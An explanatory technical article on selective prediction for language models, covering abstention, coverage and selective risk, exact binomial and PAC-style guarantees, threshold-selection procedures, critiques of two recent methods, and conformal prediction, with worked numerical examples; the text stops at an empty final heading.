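# Selective prediction for language models: what abstention guarantees prove and how much abstention they cost

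## What does it mean for a language model to abstain with a guaranteed error rate?

Selective prediction lets a system decline some questions so that it errs less often on the ones it answers. For a language model, declining can mean replying "I don't know", asking for more context, or handing the question to a person or a stronger system. Engineers have studied the idea since the 1950s, mostly under the name "classification with a reject option". It matters for language models because they produce fluent answers whether or not they have the facts. A guarantee uses a limited number of labelled examples to assure the user that the error rate among the answers returned will stay within a limit the user chooses, say 2%.

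In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but nothing in the wording of the replies shows this.

The paper traces such guesses to how language models are first trained and how they are tested. A model first learns by fitting the statistics of a large body of text. Facts that recur there, such as the capitals of countries, are easy to learn. A private person's birthday may occur once or never, and the model can't infer it from other people's birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate at this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts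 occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could correct this, but developers choose and tune their models on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On those tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the disincentive to abstain in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test twice, and kept the first answer only if the model judged the two consistent. Right answers fell from 71% to 61% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9% (own arithmetic from the paper's scores). Someone who has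 to rely on the answers would probably accept that trade, but the model would score ten points lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short companion article, points out that errors of this kind are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The hard part is choosing when. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that prompting alone did not produce reliable self-assessment in the open models they tested, so simply asking a model whether it can answer seems not to be enough, at least for small models. Training helped, but a trained model can abstain at about the right rate and still often abstain on the wrong questions. After one kind of fine-tuning, a small Qwen model chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, yet only 79.0% of its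 decisions to attempt or abstain were right.

### Coverage and selective risk

A system that abstains by rule has five parts. The answering model produces an answer. A confidence score is a number attached to that answer, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right; it may come from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a small separate network trained to predict success. The threshold is the score below which the system abstains. A grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, labels answers right or wrong. The calibration set is a collection of n labelled examples, kept apart from training and testing, on which someone chooses the threshold. (Some papers use an uncertainty score instead, where a low number means confidence. The inequality then flips and nothing else changes.)

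Every error rate here is based on which answers the grader marked wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment the grader was a language model, GPT-4.1, and Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders make mistakes.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and the abstention rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered questions. The table below gives both for ten invented answers, sorted by score. In each row, the threshold equals that row's score, so the system answers that question and all those above it.

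| Confidence score | Grade | Coverage | Selective risk | Answered and wrong, as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 25.0% | 10% |
| 0.83 | right | 50% | 20.0% | 10% |
| 0.76 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 0.64 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% | 20% |
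| 0.41 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 0.23 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve does not rise steadily here, even though each step down in the threshold admits a less certain answer. The confident mistake at 0.88 raises selective risk from 0% to 25%, and the three right answers after it lower it to 14.3%. If the user's target risk r is 15%, a procedure that lowers the threshold until selective risk first exceeds the target stops at 30% coverage, while one that checks every row can reach 70%.

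### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage trade-off

The classical formulation of the reject option comes from C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of d. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the best policy is to answer when 1 − p is at most d and abstain otherwise. When d is 0.02, the system answers only if it is at least 98% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to exams. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

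The rule requires the true p, which nobody has for a language model. A score of 0.88 may only mean that the answer ranks above one with a score of 0.83, not that it has an 88% chance of being right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe Chow's work as solving the case where the underlying distributions are fully known, and they take up the case where the distributions are not fully known. A user states a limit ("say, 2% error"), supplies a finite sample, and wants a classifier that with high probability stays within the limit and covers as much as possible. They named the tension between these two aims the risk-coverage trade-off. Their positive results guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the sample, risk is at most one bound and coverage is at least another.

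Their proofs assume that there is no noise and that some rule in the class under study classifies every input correctly. Even under this assumption, they constructed a distribution for linear classifiers on which any learner required to make zero errors must abstain on every input.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the idea closer to present practice by adding a rule for rejecting inputs to an already trained neural network. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while answering for almost 60% of the test images. They used a lenient standard, counting an answer as an error only if the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses.

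Chow's formulation limits the risk of each answer, while the target-risk formulation limits only the average risk across the answers given. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the optimal strategy under a target as the one that maximises coverage while keeping selective risk at or below the target. A system using Chow's rule with d at 0.02 refuses to give any answer that has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. A system with a target risk of 2% may give an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong, as long as enough safer answers offset it.

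### Three different error rates

The "error rate" of an abstaining system can mean at least three things. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. Overall risk is the probability that an answer is wrong when the model has to answer everything. Selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system returned it. What the paper calls generalized risk is the probability that the system both answers and is wrong.

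With the threshold at 0.60 in the table, the system answers seven of the ten questions and gets one wrong. Its selective risk is 1/7, or 14.3%. The share of all questions that are answered and wrong is 1/10, or 10%. Without abstention, the error rate is 3/10, or 30%.

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly equals coverage times selective risk, which makes it a misleading number to advertise. Suppose a model that is wrong 30% of the time answers a random 6% of questions, so its score carries no information about which answers are right. Of the answers it returns, 30% are still wrong, but only 1.8% of all questions end in a wrong answer (own arithmetic), so a vendor could truthfully report an error figure below 2%.

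The gap is just as wide for real models. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the other 63.2%. Its coverage was therefore 36.8%, and its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was 20.8/36.8, or 56.5% (own arithmetic). When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything and got 76.7% of all questions wrong. So its "error rate" is about 21%, 57% or 77%, depending on the definition. The older o4-mini, which declined only 2.6% of questions, had a selective risk of about 79% by the same calculation. A user who has received an answer needs to know the selective risk, and the guarantees discussed here concern that quantity.

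### Measured rates, average guarantees and PAC-style guarantees

Even with the quantity settled, "the system has a selective risk of 2%" can be a claim of very different strength.

The weakest version is an error rate measured on a test set. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to predict, while a model is still writing a solution, whether it will be correct, and cut off solutions that seemed unlikely to succeed. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5 solved 43% of the problems when it answered them all. With 90% abstention, 91% of the answers it returned were correct, against 75% for the best competing method. This measured rate does not bound how far the rate on new problems may differ.

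Some of that difference is sampling noise, which grows as coverage shrinks because selective risk is measured only on answered questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states the standard bound. For a threshold fixed in advance and k answered test questions, the probability that measured and true selective risk differ by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2ke²). With 1,000 answered questions, the probability of a gap of more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3%. With 100, the formula gives a number above 1, so the bound provides no information (own arithmetic). The bound also doesn't apply as stated to a threshold chosen by its results on the same test questions. In the table above, the threshold with the lowest measured risk keeps only the top three rows, where that risk is 0%. If the true error rate at that threshold were 20%, all three answers would still be correct 51% of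 the time.

An average guarantee covers new questions: the error rate among answered questions is at most r, averaged over both the possible calibration sets and the questions that might arrive. Conformal methods typically provide this kind of guarantee. Suppose a hundred firms each draw their own calibration set and set their own threshold for a target of 2%. If fifty end up with a true selective risk of 0.5% and fifty with 3.5%, at equal coverage, the average is 2% and the guarantee has held. But each firm calibrates only once and can't tell from the guarantee which half it is in. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) state in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the average guarantee they prove does not hold for each individual threshold.

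A PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") guarantee applies to each firm individually. With probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold has a selective risk of at most r. With delta at 5%, no more than about five of the hundred firms should have a selective risk above 2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the standard method. It estimates the error rate among accepted answers at each threshold, replaces the estimate with an upper confidence bound (exact binomial bounds are one choice), and takes the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most r.

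A PAC-style guarantee is normally what a deployer wants, but it doesn't limit the error rates of the unlucky five firms. If those five got everything wrong and the other 95 had error rates of exactly 2%, the average over the hundred firms, again at equal coverage, would be 6.9% (own arithmetic). So a PAC-style guarantee at r does not automatically provide an average guarantee at the same r.

Guarantees written with the same symbols can mean different things. Wang and colleagues also state their result with probability 1 − delta, but that probability covers only the data used at an earlier stage, and the result still averages over the final calibration set. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) presents a method that makes doubtful claims vaguer and guarantees, with confidence 1 − delta, that the risk is at most the user's target plus a small allowance. Unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's double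 bound, a bound on selective risk alone does not guarantee any coverage, so a system that never answers satisfies it.

Each of these guarantees describes a set of answers rather than any single answer. A selective risk of 2% is an average over all answered questions, and the error rate can vary among them. For example, an error rate of 1% on nine tenths of the answers and 11% on the remaining tenth averages 2%. If that tenth consists of questions about drug doses, the people who ask them face an 11% error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aims to address this kind of problem by controlling risk within groups of questions. The controlled risk is still an average, but over a smaller and more relevant population.

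## How do labelled examples turn a confidence threshold into a guarantee?

Suppose a developer has n = 500 labelled questions, wants a selective risk of at most r = 2%, and accepts a failure probability delta of 5%. At a certain threshold the system answers 400 of the 500 questions. Eight errors among those 400 answers would be a rate of exactly 2%, but that would be weak evidence. A system with a true selective risk of 3% would make eight or fewer errors in 400 answers about 15% of the time. To promise 2%, the developer has to see fewer errors than eight, and the binomial distribution gives the number. (All figures for this running example are own arithmetic.)

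### A threshold fixed in advance

In the simplest case, the developer picks the threshold before looking at the calibration set. Each calibration question then ends in one of three ways: the system abstains, answers correctly or answers wrongly. If the questions are independent draws from one population, the number of errors k among m accepted answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The coin's bias is the true selective risk R, which nobody knows. The chance of seeing k or fewer errors is

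P(k or fewer errors) = Σ C(m, j) · R^j · (1 − R)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to place j errors among m answers. This chance shrinks as R grows. The upper bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 is the value of R at which the chance equals delta. If the true risk were any higher, a count this low would turn up with probability below delta. So whatever the true risk is, the bound falls below it for at most a share delta of possible calibration sets.

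The formula is simplest when none of the m accepted answers is wrong. If the true error rate is R, the chance of m right answers in a row is (1 − R)^m, and setting this equal to delta gives a bound of 1 − delta^(1/m). To certify an error rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 149 accepted answers with no errors. Certifying 1% takes 299. With errors in the sample, the 2% target requires 236 accepted answers if one is wrong, 313 if two are and 386 if three are.

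For the 400 accepted answers in the example, the bounds are as follows.

| Errors among 400 accepted answers | Measured selective risk | Clopper-Pearson upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.18% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 1.57% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.93% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 2.27% |

The developer can therefore tolerate three errors, a measured rate of 0.75%. Statistical software can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k, which is Beta(4, 397) for three errors.

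Statisticians call this bound "exact", meaning that the failure probability never exceeds delta. It is usually somewhat below delta because errors come in whole numbers. For example, a system with a true risk of exactly 2% makes three or fewer errors in 400 answers 4.1% of the time and four or fewer 9.7% of the time, so no cut-off gives exactly 5%.

The finite-sample margin (the gap between the observed rate and the guaranteed rate) is more than a percentage point here, which is large relative to a 2% target. As a result, systems that meet the target often fail the test. A system with a true selective risk of 1% would pass only 43% of the time, and one with a true risk of 0.5% would pass 86% of the time.

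Some papers replace the binomial calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a closed-form bound equal to the measured error rate plus √(ln(1/delta)/(2m)). For 400 accepted answers the added term is 6.1 percentage points, so the bound can't go below 6.1% even if every answer is right. To certify 2%, a developer would need 3,745 accepted answers, all of them right, which is 25 times the 149 that the exact bound requires. For a given delta, the added term depends only on m, so it has to be large enough for error rates near 50%, where error counts vary most. This makes it larger than necessary for error rates near 2%, where counts vary far less.

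Dong and Shinnou, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested both bounds on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. At a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound gave no usable threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data for six of the seven models, while the Clopper-Pearson bound gave one in at least one split for every model.

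### Choosing the threshold on the same examples

Developers rarely know the right threshold beforehand, so they want to try many and keep the passing one with the highest coverage. Each try is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

Suppose the score carries no information and the true error rate is just above 2% at every threshold, so no threshold should be certified. The developer ranks the 500 calibration answers by score, tries every threshold, and keeps any whose 95% bound on the error rate is at most 2%. At least one threshold will pass in about 12% of calibration sets (own arithmetic), more than twice the 5% failure probability the developer meant to accept. The failure probability would be even higher if the tests didn't overlap so heavily. For example, the 301 most confident answers include all of the 300 most confident.

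One remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the developer picks a threshold on a development split and certifies it on a calibration split. Only one threshold is tested on the calibration split, so that test can use the full delta, but fewer examples are left for certification. If the developer in the running example uses 200 questions to choose and 300 to certify, and coverage stays at 80%, the certificate is based on 240 accepted answers and allows at most one error.

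The other standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The developer lists K candidate thresholds before seeing any calibration labels and computes a bound for each at failure probability delta/K. The chance that at least one of the K bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, which is delta, so the developer may pick any threshold that passes. *SIFT* (2026), which applies selective certification to checking models' written reasoning, uses this rule. It also warns developers not to call the result a finite-sample guarantee if they replace the exact bound with a normal approximation.

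Bonferroni is safe, but it makes each threshold harder to pass as the list grows. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 2% target, a threshold needs at least 491 accepted answers without an error to pass, nearly the whole calibration set of 500.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes an early way to shorten the list of thresholds to test. The algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence score and tests a threshold in the middle. If the exact upper bound there is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 500 examples take nine steps, and the algorithm computes each bound at failure probability delta/9 instead of delta/500.

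In the running example, delta/9 is 0.56%. If the true risk is 2%, the probability of at most one error in 400 answers is 0.28%, which is below that limit, but the probability of at most two is 1.3%, which is above it. So the algorithm allows only one error among the 400 accepted answers, while a threshold fixed in advance could have three.

The division by nine accounts for the nine thresholds the search visits. The published proof treats each one as fixed, but the labels determine which nine they are. For a preset list of candidates, dividing by nine is still sufficient if true selective risk never falls as the threshold comes down. Until it makes a mistake, the search then follows a single path set by the true risks, moving down from every good threshold and up from every bad one. If it wrongly rejects a good threshold, it moves to stricter ones, which are all good too. Only the bad thresholds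 on that path can cause a false certificate, and there are at most nine of them. This argument fails if the true curve has dips, as the curve for the ten invented answers did.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem covers the bound the algorithm reports, not the target the user set. If no threshold meets the target, the reported bound will be above it, so the user has to compare the two.

Their experiments used large calibration sets, so the gap between the measured error rate and the target was small. For ImageNet, they calibrated on about 25,000 images with delta at 0.1%. At the 2% target, the threshold chosen for ResNet-50 accepted 59.4% of the calibration images, with a measured error rate of 1.81%. On about 25,000 other images, coverage was again 59.4% and the error rate was 1.89%. Under the stricter and more common standard, in which only the network's top guess counts, coverage at the same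 target fell to 25.9%.

The experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, had only about 5,000 calibration images. To certify an error rate of at most 2%, the algorithm needed a measured error rate of 1.19%, and it accepted 21.3% of the test images. The finite-sample margin, which is the gap between the certified and measured error rates, was about 0.2 percentage points with about 15,000 accepted images and about 0.8 with about 1,000 (my calculation from the paper's tables).

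### Fixed-sequence testing

The developer does not need to divide delta if they test thresholds in a set order and stop at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) brought this procedure from medical statistics to the calibration of machine-learning models.

For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the null hypothesis that selective risk exceeds r. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than the developer saw if the error rate were exactly r. It is 0.041 for three errors in 400 and 0.097 for four. The p-value is at most delta exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most r.

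Fixed-sequence testing requires the developer to order the thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, normally from strict to permissive. The developer then tests each threshold in turn at the full delta, stopping at the first that fails. Every threshold that passed has a certificate, and the developer uses the most permissive of them.

The table below applies this to six preset thresholds and invented error counts, again with 500 calibration examples, r = 2% and delta = 5%.

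| Accepted answers | Errors seen | Errors tolerated at delta = 5% | Errors tolerated at delta/6 (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 250 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 350 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 450 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies the first five thresholds and stops when the sixth fails. The fifth threshold accepts 400 answers, or 80% coverage. The Bonferroni correction certifies no threshold, even with only six candidates.

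*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the proof. A threshold is bad if its true selective risk exceeds r. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can't certify any bad threshold unless the first bad one on the list passes. The order of the list and the true risks don't depend on the calibration labels, so this first bad threshold is fixed, and it passes with probability at most delta. The proof doesn't require risk to rise steadily as the threshold falls. A poor order doesn't break the guarantee, but it tends to make the procedure stop early.

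Angelopoulos and colleagues found large gains over Bonferroni in their experiments. One experiment was selective classification on ImageNet, with 5,000 calibration images, a target of 15%, a delta of 10% and a grid of about 1,000 thresholds. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same procedure to lengthen recommendation lists until a test fails.

The weakness is that one unlucky early result ends the search. In the table, the first error falls between the 200th and the 250th answer. If it had been among the top 200, the procedure would have failed at its first step and certified nothing, even though all the later counts would be the same.

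The starting point matters for a similar reason. At a 2% target and 95% confidence, no threshold with fewer than 149 accepted answers can pass, so a sequence that begins at the strictest threshold always stops immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. That minimum was enough for their 15% target, which can be met with 15 accepted answers at delta = 10% if all are correct, but it would be far too low for a 2% target. A developer with a strict target can use separate data to choose a suitable starting threshold.

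*Learn then Test* also describes a version with several starting points, each with an equal share of delta. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend it when neighbouring thresholds give closely related results but nobody knows in advance which ones have the lowest risk. Splitting delta gives up some of the advantage of a single start, but it protects against a bad one.

### Two recent versions for language models

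Two recent methods, CIC (Dong and Shinnou) and *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), apply Clopper-Pearson bounds to question answering. Both use an uncertainty score, so a higher threshold lets more answers through. Both aim for a PAC-style guarantee on selective risk, and the weak point in both is how they handle many thresholds.

Dong and Shinnou's theorem is sound on this point because it uses a grid of K thresholds chosen in advance and computes each bound at delta/K. For their implementation, they state that selective risk is nearly monotonic and that the method therefore uses fixed-sequence testing with the full delta. But the published algorithm isn't fixed-sequence testing, because it scans every uncertainty score in the calibration set and updates its choice whenever a bound is at or below the target, without ever stopping at a failure. Near-monotonicity doesn't make this rule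 valid. The same rule failed 12% of the time in the example above, where the true risk was the same at every threshold and therefore perfectly monotonic. Stopping at the first failure would fix the problem, provided the list of thresholds and the starting point were set beforehand.

The experiments test seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The uncertainty score is semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. The paper uses half of each dataset for calibration, without stating the number of examples, and averages results over 100 random splits. The table shows the Clopper-Pearson results for four of the models at a target of 5%. Selective risk and coverage are averages over the splits where the method found a threshold.

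| Model | Dataset | Error rate without abstention | Selective risk | Coverage | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TriviaQA | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62.1% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 11.5% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CommonsenseQA | about 24% | 4.0% | 17.6% | 34 |
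| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 16.3% | 3.8% | 23.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna-13B | CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 |
| Vicuna-13B | TriviaQA | 11.6% | 3.7% | 56.7% | 0 |

These reductions in error are useful, but an average below 5% doesn't confirm the guarantee, which concerns how often a single calibration fails. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, selective risk averaged 4.4% across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the spread was roughly normal, about one split in six had a test error rate above 5% (own arithmetic). This doesn't prove that the method failed, because part of the spread is noise in the test half of each split. A direct check would need a test set large enough to make this noise negligible.

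Vicuna-13B's average selective risk of 5.5% on CommonsenseQA is above the target, but this could happen even under a valid PAC-style guarantee. A split with no threshold counts as a success, because a system that never answers makes no errors. Suppose every threshold for some model has a true risk just above the target. A valid method will then return no threshold at least 95% of the time, and every threshold it does return will be bad. So the 95% doesn't carry over to the cases where a certificate exists, and developers should be wary of a certificate obtained only after several failed calibrations.

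*COIN* has a different problem with its thresholds. Its formal rule selects the largest threshold at which the upper bound on the error rate, there and at every smaller threshold, is within the target. This is a form of fixed-sequence testing, so the paper is right that it needs no Bonferroni correction. But taken literally, the rule can never select a threshold, because at the smallest thresholds the system accepts only one or two answers, and the 95% upper bound after a single right answer is 95%. The formula needs a preset starting point. The paper's implementation section instead takes the largest threshold that meets the constraint and justifies this by near-monotonicity, which again leaves out the stopping rule.

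*COIN*'s main experiments also use TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, with five language models, delta at 5% and half of the data for calibration. With Qwen2.5-14B and a target of 15%, the average selective risk was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. When calibration used only a tenth of the data, the averages fell to 13.1% and 10.2%, as expected, because a smaller calibration set widens the margin and the method then picks a stricter threshold.

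The paper reports power, the share of correct answers that the system keeps, rather than coverage. On CommonsenseQA with the same model and target, power was 0.85, compared with 0.49 for conformal alignment, an earlier method. Runs whose test error rate exceeded the target count as zero power.

That scoring convention explains an odd result. With Vicuna-13B and a target of 25%, the Hoeffding version had a power of 0.92 and the Clopper-Pearson version only 0.79. The Clopper-Pearson bound is never above the Hoeffding bound on the same data, so the Clopper-Pearson version must accept at least as many answers. Its power can only be lower because more of its runs were scored as zero. If both versions ran on the same 100 splits, at least 13 of the Clopper-Pearson runs must have had a test error rate above 25% (own arithmetic). As with CIC, noise in the test half may explain many of these. The result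 is no reason to prefer Hoeffding's inequality, although the paper presents it as an advantage.

### What the guarantee assumes

The binomial calculation requires calibration questions drawn independently from the population the system will serve. Dong and Shinnou state a weaker assumption, that the data are exchangeable, but their proof uses independence, and exchangeability alone is not enough. For example, one coin toss could decide whether all the answers, in calibration and in use, are right or all are wrong. The data would be exchangeable and the overall error rate would be 50%, but half of all calibration sets would show no errors and produce a very low bound. Many near-copies of the same question in a calibration set cause a milder version of this problem, because 400 accepted answers then carry less information than 400 independent ones.

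The labels also have to be right, because the bound limits the rate of whatever the grader counts as an error. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reaches 0.6, and *COIN* uses 0.7. These experiments therefore control the share of answers that score below a similarity cutoff, which is not quite the share of false answers, since a sentence with one wrong name can closely resemble the right one. When the target is strict, even one missed error can void the certificate. If the grader in the running example reports three errors and has missed a fourth, the correct bound is 2.27%, so the certificate for 2% doesn't hold.

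Everything that produces the answer and its score must also stay fixed from calibration onwards. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* describes its certificate as covering the complete frozen pipeline, from the generation of candidate answers to their final selection. A developer who changes the prompt after calibration has a new system with no certificate. A developer who trains the score on the calibration labels can't use the simple binomial bound, because they have chosen among far more rules than the thresholds on the list. They need a bound that accounts for the training, such as a PAC-Bayes bound.

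Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing else about the score, and the proofs use it only to decide which answers the system accepts. It need not be a probability or even be related to correctness. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its score is a random number. Selective risk is then 10% at every threshold. A fixed sequence that starts at 149 accepted answers would wrongly certify a 2% target only if all 149 were right, which has a probability of less than one in six million. The guarantee would hold, but the system would almost certainly answer no questions.

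A bad score therefore lowers coverage, but the guarantee stays valid. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network: its highest output probability, and the stability of its output when they randomly switched off some of its units. At 60% coverage, the selective risk for the network's top guess was about 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. Either score could give a valid guarantee for a 10% risk target, but a developer who used the second would have to abstain on many more images.

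## What do conformal methods promise instead?

Exact binomial bounds test a threshold against a target error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, starts from a fact about ranks. If the calibration examples and a new example are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. The usual product is a set of candidate answers that contains a right one with a stated frequency. Later methods extend the idea to single answers and abstention, but they don't all control the same error rate. (All figures for the invented examples below are own arithmetic.)

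### A worked example of split conformal prediction

Suppose a model gives each option of a multiple-choice question a probability. A developer has nine labelled questions and wants sets of options that miss the right one at most 20% of the time. The developer gives each labelled question a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.91.

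The developer then takes the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − r), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.62. For a new question, the set includes every option with a score of at most 0.62, or equivalently a probability of at least 0.38. If the four options have probabilities of 0.48, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.03, the set contains the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.90, the set contains only that one.

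The right option for the new question also has a score, which is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around the nine calibration scores. In eight of those positions the score is at most 0.62, so the set contains the right option with probability 80%. This holds regardless of the model's quality, although the sets generally have to be larger for a poor model.

Conformal papers call this frequency "coverage". Since coverage here means the share of questions that a system answers, "hit rate" is a safer name.

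The 80% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new questions. With only nine examples, about one calibration set in five produces a true hit rate below 70%. In return, the method can meet a 2% target with as few as 49 labelled examples, while the exact binomial bound needs 149 error-free answers.

### A set that contains the answer is not an answer

Someone who asks a question usually wants one reply. Suppose the method produces a set with one option for 60 of 100 questions and a set with two options for the other 40. The single option is right 42 times and the pair contains the right option 38 times, so the hit rate is the promised 80%. If the system returns the likelier option from each pair, and that option is right 22 times, then 64 of the 100 replies are right and 36 are wrong.

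Answering only when the set has one option, and abstaining otherwise, gives a selective risk of 18/60 in this example, or 30%, which is above the 20% miss rate. The guarantee covers all 100 questions together, and the many hits among the pairs offset the misses among the single options. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) makes the general point that the hit rate of prediction sets does not carry over to a selected group of cases.

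Free-form text adds another difficulty because nobody can list and score every possible answer. A system can only sample some answers, and the right one may not be among them. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues) adds a label, "everything else", for all the answers the model did not produce. A prediction set with this label always contains the right answer, but it tells the user almost nothing.

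When the target hit rate is high, some sets must include the "everything else" label. If the samples contain a right answer for 70% of questions and the user wants a 90% hit rate, at least 20% of the sets must include it. According to Noorani and colleagues, earlier set methods that ignored unseen answers were valid only for hit rates up to the model's accuracy over a few samples. Their method estimates the probability that the right answer is still unseen with the Good-Turing estimator, which in its simplest form is the share of samples that occurred exactly once. If ten samples contain one answer eight times and two others once each, the estimate is 20%. The method samples more answers when this would reduce the estimate quickly, and otherwise stops.

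### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the ranking argument from missed answers to any bounded loss that never rises as a rule becomes more cautious. The loss might be the fraction of a tumour's pixels that a marked region leaves out, with a larger region counting as more cautious. If B is the largest possible loss, the developer chooses the least cautious setting for which

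(n/(n + 1)) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ r.

The second term accounts for the worst possible loss on the new example. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r. With 500 calibration examples and a target of 2%, the rule allows at most nine errors.

The proof compares this rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the loss on the new example. The hypothetical rule chooses the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most r. Its choice doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so the new example is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss is at most r. The real rule uses the largest possible loss for the new example, so it is at least as cautious. If extra caution never raises the loss, the real rule's expected loss is also at most r.

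This last step fails when being more cautious can raise the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

When the conditions do hold, the method is efficient, but it guarantees only an average. An experiment on marking polyps in images of the gut used 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share of missed polyp pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, the measured share was above 10% in about 45% of the splits (own arithmetic), though some of the spread is noise from the 781 test images.

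### Why selective risk doesn't fit

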